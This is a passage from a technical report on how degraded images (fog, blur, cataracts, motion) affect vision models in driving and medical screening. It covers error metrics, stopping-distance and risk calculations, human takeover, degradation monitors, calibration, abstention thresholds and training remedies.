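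CKA measures changes in internal representations, not diagnostic errors. If an artefact shifted every patient's representation by the same amount, CKA would stay at 1, but a classifier trained on clean scans might classify every patient as healthy. An artefact may also lower CKA without changing the diagnoses, if it scrambles only features that the classifier does not use.

Mielcarz and colleagues also tested TumorSynth, a separate model that outlines brain tissue and tumours. They compared its outlines on corrupted and clean scans using the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by their combined size. Ghosting harmed the outlines most, and the average Dice score fell from 0.79 at the mildest setting to 0.69 at the strongest. In some scans, TumorSynth marked tissue outside the head, where the ghosts were. Yet ghosting barely affected three of the five encoders, so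 an encoder's stability is a poor guide to how the same artefact will affect another model.

The Dice scores do not measure diagnostic error either, because they compare TumorSynth's output on corrupted scans with its own output on clean ones. If it misses a tumour on both, the score does not drop. The score also averages the tumour with 17 kinds of healthy tissue, so the tumour's outline may have changed much more or much less than the average. Even the "clean" scans, which came from six Nigerian centres, were noisier and had more artefacts than a comparable Western collection.

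### Is it the image, the hospital or the patient?

Retinal Physician describes a test of seven retinal systems at two US centres for military veterans, where sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%. In a London test, sensitivity for disease that needed referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. The two tests also differed in their patients, software and rules for deciding who had the disease, so the gap may not be due to the American photographs alone.

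Comparing images of similar quality helps show whether image quality explains a difference in a model's performance between hospitals. In a hypothetical example, a model has a sensitivity of 95% on good images and 75% on poor ones at each of two hospitals. If 80% of the images of sick patients are good at the first hospital and 50% are good at the second, the model's overall sensitivity is 91% at the first and 85% at the second. The whole difference comes from the mix of good and poor images. If the model did worse at the second hospital even on good images, image quality could not explain the whole difference.

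This comparison can still mislead, because patients with poor images often differ from other patients. Rudnicka and colleagues found that the first human grader correctly referred 99.4% of patients under 30 with active proliferative retinopathy, but 91.7% of those aged 75 or over. Cataracts are a likely reason, since they are common in old age and hide the retina, but older people also have more of the other eye diseases that can confuse a grader. Because age, disease and image quality change together, the percentages alone can't separate their effects.

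The cleanest way to isolate the effect of image quality is to compare images of the same person. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* used handheld-camera photographs that doctors took of 700 people with diabetes before and after dilating their pupils. The share of patients with at least one eye that at least one grader found ungradable fell from 31.0% before dilation to 11.4% after. The share with both eyes ungradable to both graders fell from 12.0% to 1.1%. The patients and their diseases were the same, so the difference must come almost entirely from the images.

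Even after dilation, specialists could not carry out the full reference examination on 40 eyes, 37 of them because of an advanced cataract. The researchers had to exclude such eyes from their accuracy figures. Studies that exclude unreadable images in this way will tend to underestimate how badly a model serves older patients, who are more likely to have cataracts.

The graders in this study were doctors, but the same design would work for a model. Researchers could run the model on both photographs of each eye and compare its answers with the specialist's examination. This would show how many cases the model missed only because the pupil was small. Pathologists can make a similar comparison by scanning one slide on two machines. In MRI, researchers could rescan a patient who moved during the first scan. The disease would be the same in both scans, and the comparison would include the effects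 of real movement, which simulated ghosting does not.

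## When does a loss of accuracy become a danger?

A loss of accuracy becomes dangerous when it leads a car or a clinician to do the wrong thing and nobody corrects the mistake in time. A car in fog can miss a hundred distant parked vehicles without hurting anyone, then kill someone by missing one pedestrian. The danger therefore depends on what the model missed, for how long, and what happened next, as well as on how much accuracy fell.

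### From a poor image to harm

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for connecting a perception model's errors to crashes. In one example, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. If its model fails to detect an approaching vehicle for several frames, the car may begin the turn, and the two will collide if the other driver can't stop. The same error would be harmless if the car were waiting at a red light.

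Something can break this chain at every link, and the same is true in medical screening:

| Link | What can break it on the road | What can break it in screening |
|---|---|---|
| The image degrades | Wipers, a clean lens, a better exposure | Retaking the picture, dilating the pupil |
| The model gives a wrong output | Better training, another type of sensor | Better training, a check that rejects poor images |
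| The car or clinician acts on it | Slowing down, keeping track of objects that briefly disappear | A second reader |
| Nobody recovers in time | The driver brakes, or the other driver does | The patient comes back with symptoms or for the next screening |
| Someone is hurt | A lower impact speed, seat belts, airbags | A treatment that still works at a later stage |

On the road, a vision model's error can lead to harm in two or three seconds. In medical screening this can take years, which leaves more chances to catch the error but also means it may go unnoticed for a long time.

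### A car in fog

This example is illustrative. A car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, towards a stationary object. Its system takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

v·t + v²/(2a) = 27.8 × 0.5 + 27.8²/(2 × 6) ≈ 14 + 64 = 78 m

In clear air the system detects the object from further away than that, and the car stops. Now fog cuts the detection range to 60 metres. The car covers 14 metres before it starts to brake, which leaves 46 metres for braking, and it hits the object at

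√(v² − 2a × 46) ≈ 14.8 m/s, or about 53 km/h

The fog has removed less than a quarter of the distance the car needed to stop, yet the car hits the object at more than half its original speed. A braking car loses less speed per metre while it is moving fast, because it covers each metre in less time. This car needs about 48 of the 64 metres of braking to halve its speed. With a detection range of 70 metres it would hit the object at 36 km/h, and with 50 metres at 66 km/h.

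The car could avoid the crash by driving at 86 km/h, because it can stop within 60 metres from that speed. But it can slow to that speed only if its software registers that its detection range has shrunk.

Bad weather can also lengthen the braking distance. If rain cuts the detection range to 60 metres and the wet road reduces deceleration to 4 m/s², the car hits the object at 72 km/h. Salay and colleagues point out that poor visibility from rain or snow is more likely when the road is slippery, so a safety calculation shouldn't treat the two as independent.

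### Five models and a stop sign

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged models by stopping distance instead of average precision. In the CARLA simulator, a car approached a stop sign at 30 mph while five detectors, all trained on general photographs, processed its camera images. The detectors passed if their average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the distance it needs to stop on a dry road. The team ran 972 scenarios with different weather, light and obstructions, and then 1,056 that included harsher conditions.

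The detectors passed in many scenarios. Of the weather and light settings, fog and a low sun harmed performance most. However, the lowest sun setting in the first round was 10 degrees below the horizon, so the low-sun result largely reflects darkness rather than glare.

These are some of the failures that they describe in detail:

| Scenario | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 and stayed there |
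|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | about 0 | 13.5 m |
| Rain at night, same ambulance | about 0 | 12.5 m |
| Cloud, rain, fog and darkness, same ambulance | about 0 | 11 to 12 m |
| Heavy rain, fog and low sun, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Clear day, sign with altered colour and texture | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Dense fog and low sun, same altered sign | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

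The car covers about 13 of the 25.55 metres during the reaction time, so if it detects the sign at 12 or 8 metres, it passes the sign before the brakes come on. With the ambulance in the way, bad weather moved the detection point by only a metre or two, so these failures are better evidence about hidden and altered signs than about weather. The altered sign is a partial exception, because fog and low sun reduced the confidence at the braking point from 0.40 to almost zero.

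The test used by Vassilev and colleagues is too lenient in rain. It applies the dry-road distance of 25.55 metres in every simulated scenario, although their own formula gives about 51 metres for a slippery wet road. A detector could therefore pass the test in rain and still detect the sign far too late.

Confidence also sometimes fell as the car got closer. In the scenario with the tree, it rose above 0.75 at about 20 metres and then dropped well below that. A planner that relied on the confidence score might begin to brake and then stop braking.

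Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 25 mph the car needed about 19 metres to stop. At that distance all five detectors missed the sign, and their average confidence did not pass 0.75 until the car was about 13 metres away. Comparing several models would not have exposed this error, because they all made it.

The distances do not apply to any particular car on the road. CARLA's weather is simplified, its camera images don't blur at speed, and the detectors had no map, radar or lidar data.

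### Why averages mislead

Detection scores usually count each frame separately, but a crash usually requires a run of errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, drops the stopped vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash.

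Two detectors can both miss stopped vehicles in 5% of frames but differ in how often they cause a crash. If the first misses at random, the chance that it misses all of any given 14 frames is 0.05¹⁴, which is practically zero. If the second detects 95% of stopped vehicles in every frame but misses the other 5% for the whole approach, perhaps because of a drop of water on the lens, it causes a crash with one stopped vehicle in twenty.

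In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect in a simulator. They replaced the perception part of Apollo, an open-source driving system, with a program that was given every object's true position but hid some objects for random periods. When the car followed another vehicle to a red light, the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the share of frames in which the object was detected. Raising that share above about 75% made no further difference, and even a low share could be safe if the gaps were short.

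Short gaps in detection were more dangerous when a pedestrian crossed the car's path. Each time Apollo lost track of her, it treated her as a new object and could not work out her speed. When this happened in about half the frames, Apollo did not predict that she would step in front of the car and did not brake. In another test, with a pedestrian standing in the road, Apollo failed even with perfect detection because of a fault in its planner.

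Errors in position made little difference to safety in these pedestrian tests, but they matter when the car has to decide which lane an object is in. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) puts the critical error at about one metre.

A second camera helps less than its average suggests if the same fog affects both. In an invented example, fog is present in 2% of encounters with pedestrians. Each of two cameras misses 40% of pedestrians in fog and 0.2% otherwise, or about 1% overall. An engineer who multiplies the averages will expect both cameras to miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. The real figure is

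0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.002 × 0.002 ≈ 0.0032

or 32 in 10,000. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the cameras' errors in fog are unrelated, although both are looking at the same faint figure.

Averages also combine results for near and far objects, and detectors tend to miss distant or small ones first. An object twice as far away covers about a quarter as many pixels, and fog removes more of its contrast. Salay and colleagues propose counting only the errors that could cause a hazard, since a missed vehicle far away may not matter. The distance at which a miss becomes dangerous depends on speed. A car travelling at 30 mph on a dry road can safely go a little longer without detecting an object 70 metres away, but the car in the fog example needed to start reacting at 78 metres.

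### A screening programme

The average hides a similar problem in disease screening. If a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 500 (5%) have the disease, a model with 90% sensitivity finds 450 of them and misses 50.

Suppose a model screens 500 sick people and has a sensitivity of 90% on good images. If all the images are good, it misses 50 people. If a fifth of the images are poor and sensitivity on those is 70%, it misses 40 of the 400 people with good images and 30 of the 100 with poor ones. That makes 70 missed cases, 40% more than before, though overall sensitivity falls only from 90% to 86%. A sick person with a poor image is three times as likely to be missed as one with a good image, but a hospital could easily dismiss the four-point drop in overall sensitivity as chance.

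The calculation assumes that sick and healthy people are equally likely to have poor images. If the sick people are older and have more cataracts, it overstates the model's sensitivity. If 40% of the sick people had poor images, the model would miss 90 cases and its sensitivity would be 82%.

### Adding up the risk

A risk estimate has to keep the conditions separate before adding them up:

Risk = Σ (exposure × failure probability × severity of harm)

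The sum covers conditions that do not overlap, such as clear day, clear night and fog. Exposure is how often a condition occurs, failure probability is the chance of a dangerous failure in that condition, and severity is the average harm such a failure causes. Salay and colleagues use a similar sum for crashes. For each hazardous situation, they multiply its exposure by the chance of a dangerous run of perception errors and by the chance that those errors end in a crash. They then break down the chance of a dangerous run of errors by conditions such as weather and light.

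These invented figures are for a car meeting a stationary obstacle:

| Condition | Exposure | Failure probability | Serious injuries per failure | Serious injuries per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Clear night | 9% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Fog | 1% | 1 in 200 | 0.3 | 15.0 |

Fog accounts for 1% of the encounters but about three-quarters of the injuries. Halving the failure probability on clear days would prevent about one injury per million encounters, and halving it in fog would prevent seven or eight. The developer could also reduce exposure by keeping the car off foggy roads, or reduce severity by making it drive more slowly.

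The accuracy of the sum depends on its inputs. Exposure differs from place to place, and the probability of a dangerous failure is hard to measure because such failures are rare in most conditions.

### Can a driver catch the error?

Drivers can prevent a vision error from causing harm only if they have enough time to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how people take over from automated systems. It defines takeover time as the interval between the system's request and the driver's first deliberate use of the pedals or steering wheel. The review cites an analysis of 520 cases in which the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers are faster than the mean and a few are much slower, so a warning time based on the mean would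 be too short for the slow ones.

In the fog example, the car reaches the object 2.2 seconds after detecting it. A driver asked to take over at that moment who needed 2.72 seconds to respond would hit it at 100 km/h, before braking. Reports from four manufacturers of real cars give a much faster average response of 1.14 seconds, but a driver that fast would still hit the object at about 75 km/h with the same braking. The driver needs a warning about the fog itself, before the object comes into range. NHTSA's concern in the Tesla crashes is that such warnings came late or not at all. However, Liang and colleagues note that drivers may take very early warnings for false alarms.

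A driver who is watching the road can take over without being asked. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) studied 6,206 such takeovers on real roads by drivers supervising systems that steer and control speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (the gap between the vehicles divided by their closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. About a quarter of the conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

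This does not show that the drivers made things worse. They probably took over because the gap was already closing, and brakes take time to work. But taking over clearly does not end the danger at once, and the data cannot include drivers who never noticed it.

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 323 safety-critical cases in which the car was closing rapidly on the vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, that vehicle was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. They could not identify the cause, so the number of these errors that came from poor images is unknown.

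### Can a clinician?

Clinicians usually have more time than drivers, but they may trust the model too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a real system and were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, so the figures may not apply to a working clinic.

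Other experiments found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, down from 19. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. Experience seems to help, but the mammogram result shows that it isn't always enough.

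Warning clinicians that a system is unreliable may not be enough. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after such a warning. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, points out that some clinicians make the opposite mistake and reject good advice.

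A clinician who relies on the model can lose much of the benefit of being a second reader. In the screening example, the model misses 70 cases. A clinician who independently finds 80% of them leaves 14 undetected. If the model's "healthy" result lowers that share to 45%, about 38 remain undetected. The mammogram experiment varied the advice but not the image quality. With a blurred scan, the clinician would have the same wrong advice and less evidence to contradict it.

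## Can a system tell when it cannot see well enough?

A system can only partly tell when it cannot see well enough. Software can often detect that a picture is foggy or blurred, but it is much harder to predict whether the fog or blur will make a model miss something. A degradation monitor, like the one in Tesla's cars, has to make that judgement. When it finds the input too poor, it triggers a fallback, such as slowing a car down or prompting a nurse to retake a photograph.

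### Five kinds of monitor

| Monitor | Input | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-quality score | One image | Compares its statistics with those of good pictures | A quality score | Overlooks a small smear that hides a pedestrian |
| Model confidence | The model's raw score for each class | Turns the scores into probabilities and takes the highest | A number from 0 to 1 | Stays high when the answer is wrong |
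| Disagreement | The answers of several models to one image | Measures how far apart they are | A spread | Stays low when all the models make the same mistake |
| Out-of-distribution detector | The model's raw scores or internal signals | Measures how unlike the training images they are | A novelty score | Flags harmless changes and accepts some harmful ones |
| Check between sensors | Objects reported by, say, camera and lidar | Matches them by type, distance and size | Consistent or inconsistent | Does not show which sensor is wrong |

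### Why confidence alone is weak

Confidence is the cheapest of these signals because the model already computes it. A classifier gives each class a raw score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The highest probability serves as the model's confidence, and it depends only on the differences between the raw scores. An image with scores of 5, 2 and 1 gets a confidence of 94%, and so does an image with scores of 1, −2 and −3, although the second image matches every class less well. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used this number to find mistakes but warned against reading it as a direct measure of confidence.

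Object detectors have a worse problem, because they attach confidence only to the boxes they report. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that they give no estimate of whether the rest of the picture is free of obstacles. If fog hides a pedestrian and the detector draws no box, there is no low confidence value to trigger a warning.

Where a model does report confidence, the usual measure of its calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into groups of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

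ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 55% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

A low ECE does not guarantee useful warnings. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every image has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is no lower for a bad image than for a good one. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this weakness in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* but use ECE because it is popular and intuitive.

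"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared several methods on 80 corrupted versions of ImageNet, with 16 types of corruption at five severities. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity increased. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a median expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of 0.102 across the 80 versions, and its ECE was above 0.164 on the worst quarter of them. Temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number chosen on clean images, reduced these figures only to 0.072 and 0.129. Averaging the probabilities of ten separately trained networks, called an ensemble, reduced them to 0.032 and 0.053. Ten networks need ten times the computing, but five gave most of the benefit.

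In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that several newer networks are underconfident on clean ImageNet pictures. One, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, so its average confidence was probably about 77%. The newer networks' ECE fell as simulated corruption became more severe, because their accuracy fell faster than their confidence, which offset some of the original underconfidence. The lower ECE therefore does not mean that they recognised the corruption.

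Temperature scaling corrects the underconfidence on clean images, which removes this accidental protection. At the highest severity, it raised the ECE of EVA, another new network, by 0.034. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar effect in models for satellite images. At the highest severity, temperature scaling raised the ECE of one such model, Clay, by 0.017, while an ensemble lowered it by 0.153.

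When Hekler and colleagues retrained some of the networks on photographs of skin lesions, the older pattern returned, and calibration error rose along with classification error. They attribute the ImageNet result to pretraining on vast numbers of similar pictures, which medical developers rarely have.

These corruptions were all simulated. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors, trained only on clear days, on ACDC's real images of fog, rain, snow and night. The three detectors from the YOLO family were the best calibrated. But detection scores fell by up to 62.9% at night, and ECE leaves out objects that a detector never reports, so a detector can be well calibrated and still miss most of the people in a dark street.

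### Do the other signals work better?

A vision system cannot reliably tell when it is not seeing well enough. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared methods for separating a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, and none beat plain softmax confidence across a realistic range of problems that included corruption. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reached the same conclusion for medical images. Even when the confidence values are wrong, they can rank answers fairly well by how likely they are to be right, so a monitor can still make some use of them.

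Disagreement between models can reveal errors when the models fail in different ways. In one simulated scenario with sun glare and an altered stop sign, the five detectors tested by Vassilev and colleagues disagreed widely for most of the critical part of the approach, which a monitor could have used as a warning. With an ambulance partly hiding the sign, however, all five missed it at the same time, so there was almost no disagreement.

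An alarm can also compare one model's answers to two versions of a scene. *Lost in Fog* (2026) compares a driving model's written explanations for a clean and a corrupted copy of each image. With mild simulated noise, the alarm caught 78.7% of unsafe events and gave false alarms in 4.1% of normal cases. It caught fewer unsafe events under severe degradation. The method also needs a clean copy of each image, which a real car does not have.

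Out-of-distribution detectors can use information that confidence does not reflect. One common score is the energy, E = −log Σ exp(zᵢ), which is lower for familiar images, as *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) explains. The two images above with 94% confidence have energies of −5.1 and −1.1, so this score separates them.

An unfamiliar image can still be easy to classify. A new scanner, for example, may produce sharper pictures that the model handles well. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) therefore distinguishes detecting a change in the images from detecting a loss of accuracy. Corruption can also cause the detector to make mistakes. In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020), blur made one detector accept images from two unfamiliar collections about five times as often.

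A system can also check the camera against other sensors. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) compares the objects that camera and lidar detect in a zone around the car, and declares the two inconsistent after a single mismatch. The mismatch does not identify the faulty sensor. To find it, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the present scene from the previous moments and checking which sensor departs further from the prediction. Neither check helps if both sensors miss the same pedestrian, because their outputs then agree.

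### A monitor trained on corruption

Another approach is to train a network to recognise corruption directly. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, describes one for driver-assistance systems (ADAS). It takes a single colour image and estimates the severity of 12 corruptions, each from 0 to 1. It also marks the unreliable parts of the picture. A formula combines the severities into a health score:

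H = (1 − s₁)^k₁ × (1 − s₂)^k₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^k₁₂

The exponents are risk weights that Aher chose, from 0.76 for compression to 1.84 for a blocked lens. A severity of 0.4 therefore gives a health score of 0.68 for compression but 0.39 for a blocked lens. He treats scores below 0.9 as degraded and below 0.6 as critical.

He trained the network on driving images with simulated corruptions. Its health scores were off by 0.064 on average, but the correct scores come from the same formula, so this error measures only how well the network recovers the severity settings. In a more useful test, he raised each severity in steps of 0.1 and compared the point where health fell below 0.8 with the point where a YOLO detector lost 20% of its average precision.

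Seven of the 12 corruptions made the YOLO detector fail by this standard, and the monitor gave a warning before all seven failures. On average, the warning came 0.47 before the failure on the severity scale, with leads ranging from 0.10 for motion blur to 0.90 for compression. An out-of-distribution detector had a lead of 0.19. The YOLO detector's confidence and three standard image-quality scores gave no warning before the failure.

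The monitor is less useful than these leads suggest. It also warned about the other five corruptions, which never made the detector fail. With compression, a lead of 0.90 means the monitor warned at a severity of 0.1 or less, where Aher's own formula gives a healthy score of at least 0.92. A monitor that warned about every picture would have the longest lead, so a lead means little without a false alarm rate. The comparison with other signals also depends on their thresholds, since a stricter threshold would make any of them warn earlier.

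The only test on real degradation used DAWN, a collection of road photographs taken in bad weather. The monitor had not been trained on these photographs, but it identified fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for each) of 84.2%. Aher did not measure whether low health scores predicted detection failures in them. All the evidence for early warning therefore comes from simulated degradation. Tesla's degradation monitor, by contrast, has been used on real roads, where it missed glare and fog in crashes.

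### Vision-language models as judges of medical images

A hospital could ask a vision-language model whether a scan is good enough to use. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer, 2026) tested 16 freely available models on this task, five of them made for medicine. Each model rated the quality of MediMeta-C images on a scale of 1 to 5. All the corruptions were simulated, so the test does not cover real movement, cataracts or badly focused cameras.

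Even for clean images, the models' average ratings ranged from 1.5 to 4.0, so a hospital that rejected every image rated below 3 would get very different results depending on the model. Pixelation lowered the ratings most, by 20.6% on average and by 34.4% for OCT scans of the retina. This is reassuring because pixelation also did the most damage to RobustMedCLIP's diagnoses on OCT scans. Brightness changes lowered the ratings by only 0.8%.

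Some image-quality ratings rose when they should have fallen. Impulse noise raised InternVL-14B's ratings of one set of mammograms by 31.4%. Ouaari and colleagues suggest that the model may mistake the specks of noise for calcium deposits, which can be a sign of cancer. A quality check with this fault would pass noisy images that it should flag.

The wording of the question also changed the ratings. Stating in the question that a clean image came from an old device lowered the average rating by 14.7%, about 70% of the effect of pixelation. Mentioning a world-class institution raised it by 17.2%. A device's age can be a fair clue to image quality, but here the picture was the same each time. A model that rates images this way could reject good scans from a poor clinic and accept bad ones from a famous hospital.

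### Missed degradation or needless refusal

Any monitor with a threshold will accept some degraded images and refuse some good ones, and a stricter threshold reduces the first mistake but increases the second. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) defines coverage as the share of cases a system accepts and selective risk as its average error on those cases. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives a coverage-versus-error curve.

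In this invented example, a clinic takes 1,000 images, of which 800 are good and 200 are degraded. The model is wrong on 2.5% of the good images and 25% of the degraded ones:

| Threshold | Degraded images accepted | Good images refused | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 100% | 70 | 7.0% |
| Lenient | 100 | 40 | 86% | 44 | 5.1% |
| Medium | 40 | 80 | 76% | 28 | 3.7% |
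| Strict | 8 | 320 | 49% | 14 | 2.9% |

The curve is steep at first and then flattens. Going from no threshold to the lenient one prevents 26 wrong answers but makes the system refuse 40 good images. Going from medium to strict prevents only 14 more wrong answers and makes it refuse another 240 good images. The error can't fall below 2.5% however strict the threshold is, because this monitor judges only image quality and the model also makes mistakes on good images.

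An ideal monitor would refuse exactly the 70 images that the model gets wrong, leaving 93% coverage and no errors. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains why recalibration often fails to bring a system closer to this ideal. If recalibration changes the confidence values but not how the images rank by confidence, the system refuses the same images at any given coverage. Distribution shift widens the gap between the system and the ideal, according to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025).

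A driving system can't refuse to look at the road, but it can keep or discard each box its detector draws, using a confidence threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) tested such thresholds on real images. A threshold set on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects missed 28% to 36% at night. Lower thresholds brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. In DAWN's daytime-style weather categories of fog, rain, snow and sand, thresholds set separately for each category produced only 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image.

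Separate thresholds require the car to know which weather it is in, and Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify fog from the camera alone. They propose asking instead how many false alarms, λ, an engineer would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has a probability p of being a real object, dropping it has an expected cost of λp and keeping it costs 1 − p. The system should therefore keep the box when

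p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 9, the rule keeps any box whose estimated probability p of being real is at least 10%. It depends on p being accurate, including in bad weather, and it can't recover an object for which the detector produced no box.

When a condition is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its error rate is low. Suppose fog is present for 1% of driving time, and a monitor recognises it 95% of the time but also raises an alarm during 2% of clear driving. About two-thirds of the time the alarm is on, the air will be clear. A driver who has learned to expect false alarms may ignore the alarm in real fog.

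### The time budget on the road

In the earlier fog example, a car travelling at 100 km/h had to slow to 86 km/h to be able to stop within its detection range of 60 metres. Suppose the monitor needs one second to notice the fog, because it checks several frames to avoid a false alarm, and the alert takes another half-second. With the mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds from the research on drivers, the budget is:

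| Step | Time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1.0 s | 28 m |
| Alert | 0.5 s | 14 m |
| Takeover | 2.7 s | 76 m |
| Total | 4.2 s | 117 m |

The car covers 117 metres in the fog before an average driver responds to the alert. If it instead begins to brake gently, at 2 m/s², when it gives the alert, it slows to a safer 86 km/h after about 92 metres, before the driver takes over. Braking during the alert is therefore better than waiting for the driver to respond, at least if the road behind is clear.

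Aher's lead times are in units of severity, so they can't be used directly in this budget. A lead of 0.5 gives five seconds if the fog thickens by 0.1 per second, but mud that hits the lens all at once gives no warning, however good the monitor is.

### Every fallback has its own risks

Aher suggests a longer following distance or less automation when the camera is degraded, and a handover or a safe stop when its condition is critical, but he did not test these responses. He also points out that the right action can differ for the same health score, since a blocked lens may need cleaning, while fog requires a lower speed.

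Slowing down shortens the distance the car needs to stop, but a sudden drop in speed can surprise the driver behind, whose view may be just as poor. Slowing down also does not protect against some hazards, such as the flooded road in the Waymo recall.

Stopping removes the danger of driving into something, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle for other drivers. With the same visibility and braking as in the fog example, a driver arriving at 100 km/h would hit it at about 53 km/h. Stopping in a lay-by is much safer, but the car has to use the same degraded cameras to find one.

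Handing control to the driver works best when the problem affects only the camera. A driver can see past a drop of water on the lens. In dense fog, the driver may see no better than the car and has had no time to get used to the road. If the driver doesn't respond, the car needs to slow down or stop by itself.

In a clinic, the first option is usually to retake the image. Retaking a retinal photograph is quick and can fix a blink or poor focus, but not blur caused by a cataract. Repeating a CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation. Repeated attempts also give a bad image more chances to pass. If an unusable picture has a 20% chance of getting through the quality check each time, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 49%.

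Referral lets a specialist decide, but it takes time and the patient has to travel, as patients with refused images in Thailand found. In the invented clinic, the medium threshold prevents 42 wrong answers. If each image belongs to a different patient and only 22% of those referred attend, as in the trial of young people with diabetes, about nine of those 42 patients will see a specialist. The other 33 will have no diagnosis, and the model's error rate won't include them.

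## Do better training, image restoration and extra sensors close the gap?

Each of these remedies closes only part of the gap in performance between clean and degraded images. Better training helps most when a degraded image still contains enough information and resembles the network's training images. Restoration can make an image easier to use, but it can't recover what the camera never recorded. Extra sensors help most when they fail in different conditions from the camera.

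### Training on worse images

The simplest remedy is data augmentation. Software randomly alters labelled training images, for example by blurring them or shifting their colours, and keeps the labels. The network is trained to give the right answer for the altered images too, so it learns to rely less on details that the alterations remove. This adds some computing time during training but none when the network is in use.

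Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, compare several training methods, including one of their own. They test the networks on ImageNet-C and on a set of ten other corruptions, which shows whether a gain carries over. These are some of their results. Lower corruption errors are better:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption error on ImageNet-C | Corruption error on the ten others |
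|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 75.7% | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| The same with Suppress and Diversify | 74.5% | 72.4% | 78.2% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 80.7% | 66.5% | 66.1% |
| The same with Suppress and Diversify | 79.5% | 61.5% | 65.0% |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8% | 74.8% |
| The same with Suppress and Diversify | 74.9% | 68.1% | 75.4% |

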